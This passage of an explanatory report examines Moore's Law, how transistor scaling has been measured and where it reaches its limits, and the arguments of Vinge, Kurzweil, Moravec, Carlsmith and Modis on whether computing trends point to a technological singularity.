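# Moore's Law, the limits of transistor scaling, and the technological singularity

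## What Moore's Law measures and what a technological singularity is

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components a computer chip can hold at the lowest cost per component doubles at a steady interval. In 1965, Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year. In 1975, he revised it to about two years. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes too fast or too strange to predict, usually because machines more capable than people are driving it.

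Writers have linked Moore's Law to the singularity for decades. The best-known early example is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge forecast the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Sceptics reply that a transistor cannot be smaller than the atoms it consists of. Both sides rely on a trend line that Moore drew for a much narrower purpose. He recalled in a Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), that he had only wanted to show that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap, and that his argument did not depend on the forecast being precise.

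### Switches, chips and nodes

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on a control terminal, called the gate, opens or closes a short channel through which current can flow. A handful of transistors wired together can perform one logic operation, such as outputting a 1 only when both inputs are 1. A modern processor contains billions of transistors.

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a circuit whose switches and wiring are formed together in a single piece of silicon. Factories make many copies at once on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, which they then cut into separate chips. Defects spoil some of the copies, and the share that works is called the yield. A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as "2 nm" (two nanometres, or billionths of a metre) and "A14", but the names no longer correspond to the size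 of any part of the chip. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip.

The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double, which stays constant as long as the growth is exponential. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over ten years, a quantity grows by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every year, about 100 if it doubles every 18 months, and 32 if it doubles every two years.

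### The cheapest number of components

In the mid-1960s, it was far from obvious why anyone outside the military would want an integrated circuit. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled that one cost significantly more than the same circuit built from individual parts, and that critics also pointed to low manufacturing yields. Only 10 to 20 percent of the transistors that factories made at the time worked. If each transistor works with probability 0.2, a circuit of eight works with probability 0.2⁸, or less than three in a million.

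Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable with those of single devices, and that raising yields further took engineering effort but no new science. The silicon and the package cost about the same whether a simple circuit holds five components or ten, so at first the cost per component falls almost in proportion as the number rises. But each added component can also fail, which lowers the yield. The cost per component reaches a minimum when the falling yield begins to outweigh the saving, and then rises again.

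A simplified formula, not Moore's own, shows how the minimum cost per component shifts. Suppose a chip holds n components, costs C to make regardless of n, and works with probability Y. Each component on a working chip then costs C/(nY). If a defect ruins each component with the same small probability a, Y is roughly e^(−an), and the cost per component, C·e^(an)/n, is lowest at n = 1/a. A process that ruins one component in 50 has its minimum at 50 components. Halving the defect rate moves the minimum to 100 components and halves the cost of each. Better manufacturing therefore raises the most economical number of components per chip and lowers the cost per component, which is the pattern Moore saw in his data.

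Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component down to a tenth of its 1965 level, and to 65,000 by 1975. The 1975 figure is a rounded power of two. His graph began with a single transistor, which Fairchild introduced in 1959, and ended with a chip of about 60 components in the company's laboratory in 1965. Sixty is close to 64, which is six doublings in six years. Ten more yearly doublings give 64 × 1,024 = 65,536.

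The evidence for this projection was thin. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an internal draft of the article drew the line through five points. The published numbers are also not quite consistent, since doubling every year from 64 gives about 2,000 components in 1970, twice the 1,000 in the text. But the article did show that there was no obvious obstacle. With the tolerances already in use, 250,000 components would fit on a square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were already an inch or more across.

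The article's cost argument concerns the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, whereas later charts of Moore's Law show the most complex chips on sale. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explained that he had treated the two as nearly the same because costs rise so steeply beyond this number that nobody would build a chip much more complex than that. That is a reasonable assumption about a young industry selling to sceptical buyers, but counting the transistors on the largest chip of a given year does not by itself test the claim about cost.

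### Why one year became two

By 1975 the most complex chips had stayed close to the line. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, a talk to an engineering conference, took the growth apart to see whether it could go on. From the first transistor of 1959 to a 16,384-bit memory chip of 1975, the rule of yearly doubling implied growth of about 65,000-fold. Three things had contributed:

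- Chips had become about 20 times larger in area.
- Finer lines and spaces had raised density about 32-fold. Line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres (millionths of a metre) in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and halving the width of everything on a chip makes room for four components where one stood before.
- Area and finer lines together explain a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 he put down to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers wasted less of the surface on isolating components from one another and on connecting them.

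These factors multiply, so they are easier to compare in doublings. Chip area supplied about 4.3 of the 16 doublings, finer dimensions 5, and cleverness 6.7. Cleverness contributed the most, but it was about to run out. The 1975 memory was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which passes packets of charge along a row of electrodes and needs no contacts inside the array, so its active parts already lay side by side. Moore thought better packing could yield at most another factor of four.

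Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain over 16 years, or one every 20 to 21 months. Moore's forecast was a little more cautious, saying that the slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. Twenty years later, he found that chips had followed the product of area and finer dimensions more closely than a two-year doubling.

Moore predicted the new slope more accurately than he predicted when it would begin. He expected yearly doubling to continue for several more years because Intel had larger CCD memories nearly ready. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from a chip's own packaging could erase stored bits, and that CCDs were especially sensitive to them. The larger memories never reached the market, and the slope changed at once. "I knew too much," Moore wrote of the episode. His 1975 forecast was still better reasoned than his 1965 forecast,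 which had extended a trend without asking what produced it. In 1975 he considered the trend's causes and which of them could last, and his error came from relying on inside knowledge about products.

### The eighteen-month version, and four quantities under one name

Many accounts give the doubling time as 18 months, but Moore never did. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003), a news report on a speech at a chip conference, traces the figure to David House, an Intel executive. House took the 1975 revision, a doubling of the number of transistors every two years, and inferred that computer performance would double every 18 months. Performance can grow faster than the transistor count because smaller transistors also switch faster. "House said 18 months, not me," Moore told the audience, but Kanellos reports that computing power was then doubling about every 20 months, close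 to House's figure.

eWeek, apparently covering the same speech, misreported the correction. It applied House's 18-month figure to the number of transistors and dated the revision to 1985 instead of 1975.

The mix-up matters because performance and transistor count are different quantities, and at least four have gone by the one name.

| Quantity | What it counts | Pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
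| Components per chip | Transistors and other parts on one chip | Doubling yearly until 1975, then about every two years | Moore, 1975 |
| Transistor density | Transistors per square millimetre | Doubling with each process generation, at first every three years and later every two | Moore, 2006 |
| Cost per transistor | What a buyer pays for one transistor | Down roughly ten-million-fold between 1960 and 1995, for memory chips | Moore, 1995 |
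| Speed | The rate at which a processor carries out instructions | Doubling about every 20 months as of 2003 | Kanellos |

The number of components on a chip depends on both their density and the chip's size. Between 1959 and 1975 the count rose about 65,000-fold, but chips also grew 20-fold, so density rose only about 3,300-fold. A manufacturer can therefore raise the count for a while by making bigger chips, without shrinking the components. Neither a higher count nor greater density guarantees a lower cost per transistor, since a denser chip may need a much more expensive factory. A ten-million-fold fall in cost over 35 years works out to one halving every 18 months, which happens to match the doubling period often quoted for Moore's Law and probably added to the confusion between these measures.

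For about three decades the differences hardly mattered. As Moore put it in 1995, making transistors smaller improved everything at once: speed went up, power consumption went down, and the cost of doing things electronically dropped. Part of the reason was Dennard scaling, the rule that when a transistor's size and voltage shrink together, it runs faster while power per unit of area stays constant. That rule failed in the mid-2000s, and since then anyone claiming that "Moore's Law" has ended or continues has needed to specify which of the four they mean.

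Moore did not mind people using "Moore's Law" broadly. In 1995 he observed that the term had come to cover almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on semi-log paper, where exponential growth looks straight because each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value. He wrote in the 2006 essay that the law "is really about economics". This report uses "Moore's Law" to mean the number of components on a chip at minimum cost per component, and refers to the other quantities by their own names.

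### What a singularity is

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero, because its magnitude grows without limit as x approaches zero. An exponential curve has no such point. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes very large, but it stays finite and the way it grows never changes. To reach infinity by a fixed date, a quantity must grow hyperbolically, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

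The Moore's Law curve itself has no singularity, so anyone who argues from it to a singularity has to add either a threshold that steady growth will cross or a process that shortens the doubling time.

Four statements of the idea have shaped the discussion. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, reported a conversation about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, in a passage that Vinge reprints, that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge describes the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be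 discarded and a new reality rules". Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, described it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a future period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and dated it to 2045.

These four accounts make different predictions. Ulam's sentence is about the pace of technology in general and does not mention thinking machines. Vinge noticed this and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Good's version depends on a feedback loop in which machines improve machines, and it does not specify how fast hardware must improve outside that loop. Vinge's version requires a mind beyond the human level, however it comes about. A stall in chip manufacturing would therefore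 greatly affect Kurzweil's date, but would affect Good's mechanism much less directly.

### Four claims inside one question

Someone who asks whether Moore's Law and its limits are related to a singularity could have any of four claims in mind, and the same fact about chips may support one and undermine another.

Vinge's forecast assumes that the hardware trend will continue and bring about a singularity, and he said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Whether it does depends partly on how much hardware is enough. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, guesses ranged from computers being within a factor of a thousand of the human brain to their falling short of it by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, the first gap would take about 20 years to close and the second about 66. A singularity would also require software that turns the hardware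 into intelligence, and Vinge expected writing it to be "a tricky process". Kurzweil's version of the claim replaces transistor counts with price-performance, the computing operations per second that a dollar buys, so that the trend can continue after transistors stop shrinking.

The trend also has to last, and an example from Moore shows why that can't be assumed. In 1975 he noted that wafers were growing about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing. According to Moore, a colleague at Intel later calculated that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The industry's largest wafers in the following years measured about 12 inches.

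Limits on transistor scaling would rule out a singularity only if growth ended before machines reached whatever threshold matters and no other source of progress took over. The argument from the size of atoms rests on a premise that is hard to dispute, which Moore stated in the speech that Kanellos reported: "No physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever." But this shows only that the growth must end. If machine intelligence proved impossible, or the brain proved far more powerful than most people at the workshop believed, Vinge also expected hardware curves to level off, in the early 2000s. He thought this would happen because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, so the levelling would be as much a result of missing machine intelligence as a barrier to it.

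A single change in the pace of Moore's Law is weak evidence of a technological singularity. If a singularity is the point at which models of the future fail, the failure of the computer industry's most reliable model might be an early instance, but the direction of the change matters. Doubling times keep shrinking in hyperbolic growth but lengthen on an S-curve, where growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The trend has already changed in both directions for ordinary reasons. It slowed in 1975 because designers had used up the wasted space on the chip. Later, by Moore's account, the interval between process generations fell from three years to two because companies had recognised the pattern and each wanted to get ahead of its competitors. A long run of ever shorter doublings would be stronger evidence of a singularity.

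**Moore's Law could continue without a singularity, and a singularity could happen without Moore's Law.** Transistors could keep shrinking for decades without producing a singularity if nobody finds out how to turn more of them into more intelligence. A singularity could also arrive after transistors have stopped shrinking, through better software, more of the same chips, or something other than computers. Even a firm date for the last shrink of the transistor would therefore leave the date of a singularity open. Still, the two are probably not fully independent, since it is hard to believe that the cost of computing makes no difference to what people can build with it. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence and thought that all but one, biological improvement of the human brain, depended in large part on better computer hardware.

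## The view that computing growth outlasts the transistor and leads to a singularity

The best-known argument from computing trends to a singularity does not require transistors to keep shrinking. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early case for it in *Mind Children* (1988), and Ray Kurzweil turned it into a general theory of technology. Both treat the integrated circuit as one stage in a trend that started decades earlier and will continue after it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected Moore's Law to end "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, but thought that computers would keep improving exponentially.

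### Five kinds of machine on one curve

Kurzweil's evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. The machines belong to five generations of hardware, which he calls paradigms:

- Electromechanical calculators, such as those that tabulated the 1890 United States census.
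- Relay computers, in which electromagnets opened and closed the switches. Codebreakers used them in the Second World War.
- Vacuum-tube computers, whose switches were glass bulbs with the air pumped out. The broadcaster CBS used one to predict Eisenhower's election as president.
- Computers wired together from separate transistors, which served in the first space launches.
- Computers with integrated circuits, the only paradigm that Moore's Law describes.

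Price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, can be measured for both a census tabulator and a personal computer, unlike the number of components per chip. It reflects better design as well as smaller parts.

In Kurzweil's account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, which flattens as the method reaches its limits. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Transistors, which work in a completely different way, then took over. A chain of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can add up to a continuing exponential.

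On Kurzweil's graph, price-performance grew faster than exponentially, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted 150 machines and found a similar acceleration, with doubling times of two years after World War II, 18 months in the 1980s, and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

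### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the bend with his "law of accelerating returns," which holds that an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. He applies this to both life and technology. In computing, engineers use existing machines to design new ones, and each success attracts more money, which further increases the rate of growth.

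A small mathematical model in the essay shows how the two layers combine. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW for some constant k, and both quantities grow exponentially. Now suppose that spending on computing also grows exponentially, at rate r, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending times V. The equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(rt)·W, and its solution is

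W(t) = W(0) · exp[(k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay, read literally, has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly, but the curve that Kurzweil fits to his data is a true double exponential.) The fitted curve is

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

On this curve the doubling time is about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.7 in 2045. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the growth is not hyperbolic and price-performance stays finite at every date. Kurzweil accepts this, and by "singularity" he means a period of growth so fast that people without enhanced brains could not follow it.

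The model makes two generous assumptions. The first is that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know. The second is that spending on computers, the only source of the extra acceleration, keeps outgrowing the economy. It can do so only until it takes up a large share of the economy. After that, the second exponential slows to the economy's pace, and the doubling time shrinks far more slowly.

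### Why there should be a sixth paradigm

Moravec expected the trend to survive the transistor because earlier warnings of its end had proved wrong. In the mid-1970s, the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Experienced engineers wrote that chips would soon overheat, that signals would leak between wires, and that random variation in the number of impurity atoms would ruin most components. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, lower voltages and better insulators, and progress sped up. According to Moravec, many of the solutions had been available in research laboratories for years, but engineers busy perfecting established processes had barely noticed them. He therefore gave little weight to similar warnings in 1996, arguing that a way would be found where there was enough financial incentive.

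Kurzweil proposes three-dimensional computing, with many operations running in parallel, as the sixth paradigm. His model is the brain. He estimates that each connection between neurons performs only about 200 calculations per second, some ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of 2001. The brain makes up for this with about 100 trillion connections, packed into a solid volume, that work at the same time. Chips were essentially flat, so the third dimension was still available. He named carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, as one possible material and claimed that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

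Four successful handovers between paradigms are a small sample, and Kurzweil identified them after it was clear which technologies had succeeded. Moravec's point about incentives is stronger because it describes a cause. Companies that earn large sums from better computers will pay to try many alternatives, and only one has to work. But money can't guarantee that a good alternative exists, or that it will improve as quickly as the transistor did.

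Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to start taking over chips within about a decade. Neither these nor the nanotubes Kurzweil predicted have replaced the silicon transistor, which manufacturers were still shrinking after 2019. Kurzweil's prediction of parallel computing has held up better, since AI now runs largely on graphics processors that perform thousands of operations at once. However, these processors are integrated circuits, so they belong to his fifth paradigm and don't test his prediction of a sixth.

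### From a brain estimate to a date

Moravec and Kurzweil turn the trend into a forecast in the same way:

1. They estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain.
2. They plot how many operations per second $1,000 buys in each year, and extend the curve.
3. They read off the year in which the curve crosses the brain estimate.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, combined similar ingredients to argue for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

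Moravec chose the $1,000 threshold because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. He estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

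Moravec based his brain estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain. As a check, he considered Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess-playing power was about a thirtieth of this estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could devote about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because only the match itself supports the figure for Kasparov.

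Kurzweil instead counted connections, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

If price-performance doubles at a steady interval, the crossing date follows from one formula:

**date = start + doubling time × log₂(required / available)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Kurzweil's curve gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 in 2000. Reaching 2 × 10¹⁶ requires an eight-million-fold increase, or about 23 doublings. At one doubling per year, that takes until 2023, the date Kurzweil gives. Moravec says individual AI programs had 500 million instructions per second available in 1998. From that starting point, his threshold is 17.6 doublings away, which takes until 2024 at 18 months per doubling. Moravec himself predicted that home computers would reach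 the threshold before 2030.

Kurzweil argues that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move the date by relatively few years. This claim can be tested against a later and more careful estimate in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) per second. His main method multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often neurons fire and the FLOP needed for each signal that crosses a synapse. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 firings per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Kurzweil's figure falls within this range, but he reaches it by assuming at least 200 times as much activity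 at each synapse.

The difference between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. At a two-year doubling time, this moves the crossing date by about 27 years.

The table gives crossing dates on Kurzweil's curve and on a slower path. The slower path starts at 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000 in 2020 and assumes one doubling every two years. The starting value comes from the V100, a graphics processor Carlsmith cites, which cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

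| Operations per second needed | Basis | Date on Kurzweil's curve | Date on the slower path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 2013 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 2017 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 2020 | 2033 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 2024 | 2042 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's main range | 2026 | 2047 |
| 10²¹ | Unlikely to be too little, according to Carlsmith | 2037 | 2073 |

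If Kurzweil's growth curve is right, he is also right that the date when computers match the brain depends little on the estimate of the brain's computing capacity. When doublings take less than a year, underestimating that capacity by a factor of 10,000 delays the date by only about 13 years. The doubling time matters more. With 23 doublings to go in 2000, a two-year doubling time would have moved the date from 2023 to 2046.

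His curve was probably too steep. It implies about 10¹⁵ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020, a hundred times what the V100 offered. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the V100 was three years old by then and sold at data-centre prices. But even hardware with ten times its price-performance would have had to improve another 200-fold within three years to meet the 2023 date. Moravec's lower threshold and looser date look much better, since the slower path reaches 10¹⁴ around 2027.

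The brain estimates remain uncertain, as Carlsmith stresses. He notes that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion; for example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low, partly because the networks may be wasteful. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* discusses a higher estimate by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, who puts the requirement at 10²¹ FLOP/s or more and considers it out of reach this century. According to that post, how much computation brain-like algorithms need is still an open question.

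### What 2029 and 2045 rest on

Kurzweil predicts that AI will match people at every task by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Only the second prediction describes the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes both predictions, and Kurzweil kept both dates in his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Human-level AI by 2029 would require enough hardware and the right software. Kurzweil's 2001 curve projects enough hardware by 2023, which leaves about six years for the software. His preferred approach to the software was to copy the brain. Researchers would scan it in fine detail, eventually with blood-cell-sized robots travelling through its capillaries, and reproduce its design. He also described training large neural networks and letting computers read the world's literature, which is much closer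 to how today's language models learn. If human-level AI does arrive around 2029, his date will have been right even though brain scanning contributed little.

Kurzweil based the 2045 date on how much computing power he expected to be available. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as all human brains combined. At that price, spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would add a billion times that capacity annually. He expected a profound transformation at that point.

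The growth curve has no special point at 2045. If a quantity doubles every two years, its graph for one century has the same shape as its graph for the next, once the vertical axis is rescaled. The "knee", where the line seems to turn sharply upward, depends on where the graph ends. In a double exponential, the doubling time shrinks, but the curve still has no point that singles out a particular date.

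Kurzweil illustrates sudden takeoff with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. The emperor starts having trouble supplying the rice in the second half of the board. Kurzweil placed computing in 2001 at about the halfway point, after slightly more than 32 doublings. But that halfway point comes from the chessboard's 64 squares, and nobody knows how many doublings computing will have in total.

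The date therefore depends on the choice of a billion as the threshold. At the doubling time on Kurzweil's curve for 2045, a threshold a thousand times lower or higher would move the date by about seven years. The larger uncertainty is whether such capacity would transform human life at all. His claim requires people to connect their brains to machines, and even if an AI could do everything a person can in 2029, that alone would not make the connection possible.

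### Which machines go on the graph

In 2002, the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi disputed the data behind such trends. He argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law had no end in sight "simply because it never accurately described developments in microelectronics". He said people kept changing what the law measured, from components per chip to processor power to computing power at a fixed cost, and chose supporting data after the fact.

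One of Tuomi's examples is Moore's 1975 talk. The last chip on Moore's graph held 16,384 bits, but Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and then did his calculations as if it had 64,000. If the chip had only about 16,000 components, the growth that Moore credited to cleverness shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of 26. Tuomi concedes that the right count is unclear, partly because a memory chip can have a capacitor as well as a transistor for each bit.

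His second example is more relevant to Kurzweil. By 1979, Moore's line showed the maximum achievable complexity, and most of the chips Intel made in 1977 and 1978 fell one to three orders of magnitude below it. A graph of record-holders can never turn downward, and it shows little about typical machines. The same caution applies to the Kurzweil-style price-performance chart in the 2023 blog post *Moore's Law over 125 Years*, because it plots only the best machine of each period.

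KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that Kurzweil and Tuomi would debate the matter with the biologist Michael Denton at a conference that year. Kurzweil had already answered part of the objection in his 2001 essay, where he agreed that Moore's Law was a narrow and temporary trend and rested his case on speed per dollar. It is also reasonable to plot the best available machine when forecasting what will be possible. Moravec's larger sample helps Kurzweil's case too, because it includes machines that performed poorly for their price.

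An independent history of computing, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* by the economist William Nordhaus, supports the size of the trend but not its smoothness. Nordhaus found that computer performance had improved since manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. The break may be due to the arrival of electronics. Two straight lines that meet at a break can look like one line that bends steadily upward, but only a steady bend implies that doubling times will keep shrinking.

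The more recent data also favour steady growth. *Moore's Law over 125 Years*, which is sympathetic to Kurzweil's view, reports one doubling per year for the past 35 years, without further acceleration. Acceleration matters much more to the singularity than to human-level hardware. If the doubling time had stayed at the 1.2 years that Kurzweil's curve gives for 2000, his date for a $1,000 computer equal to one brain would move only from 2023 to 2028, but his date for one equal to all human brains would move from 2049 to 2068.

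### Brain-sized computers without brain-like software

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match one human brain by 2010. He was a few years early, as China's Tianhe-2 passed his brain estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2013. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s according to Carlsmith, which is 20 times Kurzweil's estimate and 4,000 times Moravec's. Yet no AI system in 2013 or 2020 could do the full range of work that a person can. If the brain estimates are roughly right, hardware powerful enough to match a brain came years before software that could do the same.

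Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to follow as researchers learned how the brain works. Moravec argued that software follows cheap hardware. By his account, the computers that AI researchers used stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because as prices fell, the money was spent on more machines for more researchers. Once the researchers' computing power began to double every year, programs that read text and recognised speech improved quickly. Programs that had relied on hand-written rules could now learn from examples, which took far more computation.

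Moravec's explanation fits the gap well, since few AI researchers had a machine like Tianhe-2 to themselves. But it doesn't specify the delay between hardware and software, so the forecast gives no firm date for human-level AI. That makes it harder to refute, because a believer can always say that the hardware is not yet cheap enough or that the software needs a few more years.

Carlsmith distinguishes the computing power needed to run an AI system from the amount needed to train it, which neither forecast does. Training requires running the system a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played about five million games of Go against itself in training. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand, which gives Moravec's claim a concrete mechanism. But the formula must then compare the total computation needed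 for training with the amount the best-funded developer can afford, so the date at which a $1,000 computer matches the brain may have little to do with when the first comparable AI system appears.

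## The view that hardware limits rule a singularity out

Many critics of the singularity accept that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but they doubt that it can keep doing so for long enough. Their argument has four premises:

1. Anything that grows in a finite medium eventually levels off.
2. Transistors are close to the smallest size at which they can work.
3. No other technology is ready to replace them.
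4. Progress in AI requires exponentially more computing power.

If all four premises are true, AI progress will slow along with hardware progress, and there will be no runaway growth. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts from growth curves, argues for the first premise and offers some evidence for the second. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticises people who assume that something will replace the transistor. Tim Dettmers, the machine-learning researcher who puts the brain's computing power at 10²¹ FLOP/s or more, defends the second and fourth premises.

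### Growth with a ceiling

Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly while there are few of them, then faster, and then slowly again as the grass runs out. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that all natural growth follows this pattern. The simplest equation for it, the logistic, makes the rate of growth proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Its solution is an S-curve:

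X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which X reaches half of it, and α sets how steeply the curve rises. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator makes almost no difference, so the formula is approximately the exponential M·e^(α(t − t₀)).

Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every two years at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic is lower by |
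|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 14 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
| 20 | 1,025 | 506 | 51% |
| 30 | 32,800 | 970 | 97% |

Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives 1 − X/M, so the percentage in the last column equals the share of the ceiling the curve has reached. The logistic falls 10 percent below the exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, which takes 13.6 years, or nearly seven doublings, in this example. Until then, anyone whose measurements are off by 10 percent would see an ordinary exponential.

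Modis's best-known claim, that only about one order of magnitude of growth remains, comes from this calculation. He thinks most people would accept that a logistic curve is no longer exponential once the gap between it and the exponential reaches 15 percent of the logistic's value. That happens at 13 percent of the ceiling, which leaves room for roughly a sevenfold increase. He also argues that a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its potential cannot yet have a serious effect on society. In his three examples (American oil production, world population and Moore's Law), growth started to matter at between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling, which left at most a 14-fold increase to come. If computing had reached the "knee" of Kurzweil's curve, it too would have about a tenfold increase left.

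The equation sets a minimum for the remaining growth but no maximum. A trend that still looks exponential is below a tenth of its ceiling, and could be at a hundredth or a millionth, so it has at least tenfold growth left. The maximum comes from the comparison with seedlings, and there is no obvious reason why computers should need to be near their ceiling before they change society.

Modis based his ceiling for transistor counts on Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, which would multiply the number of transistors by less than 2³, or eight. The curve he fitted levels off by the late 2020s because he built that limit into it. His newest data point was Poulson, a 2012 Intel server processor with about 3 billion transistors, so his ceiling was about 25 billion. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, released in 2022, has 80 billion on a chip only about one and a half times as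 large.

### Why earlier data do not reveal the ceiling

The early part of a logistic can be written as (M·e^(−αt₀))·e^(αt). Early data determine α and the product in brackets, but not the ceiling M or the midpoint t₀ separately. A high ceiling with a late midpoint therefore produces almost the same early data as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. In the example above, raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and moving the midpoint from year 20 to year 40 changes the first ten years of data by at most about 3 percent.

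Modis acknowledges the problem. He cites a study that repeated such fits with simulated errors and found that a ceiling estimated from early data can be wrong by up to 75 percent in either direction, at 90 percent confidence. His own population figures suggest that the true uncertainty is much larger. His S-curve for world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off at around ten billion people or fewer, while his curve for the years 0 to 2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion. The choice of period changes the ceiling by a factor of more than a hundred, and an error estimate that assumes one particular curve does not capture that difference.

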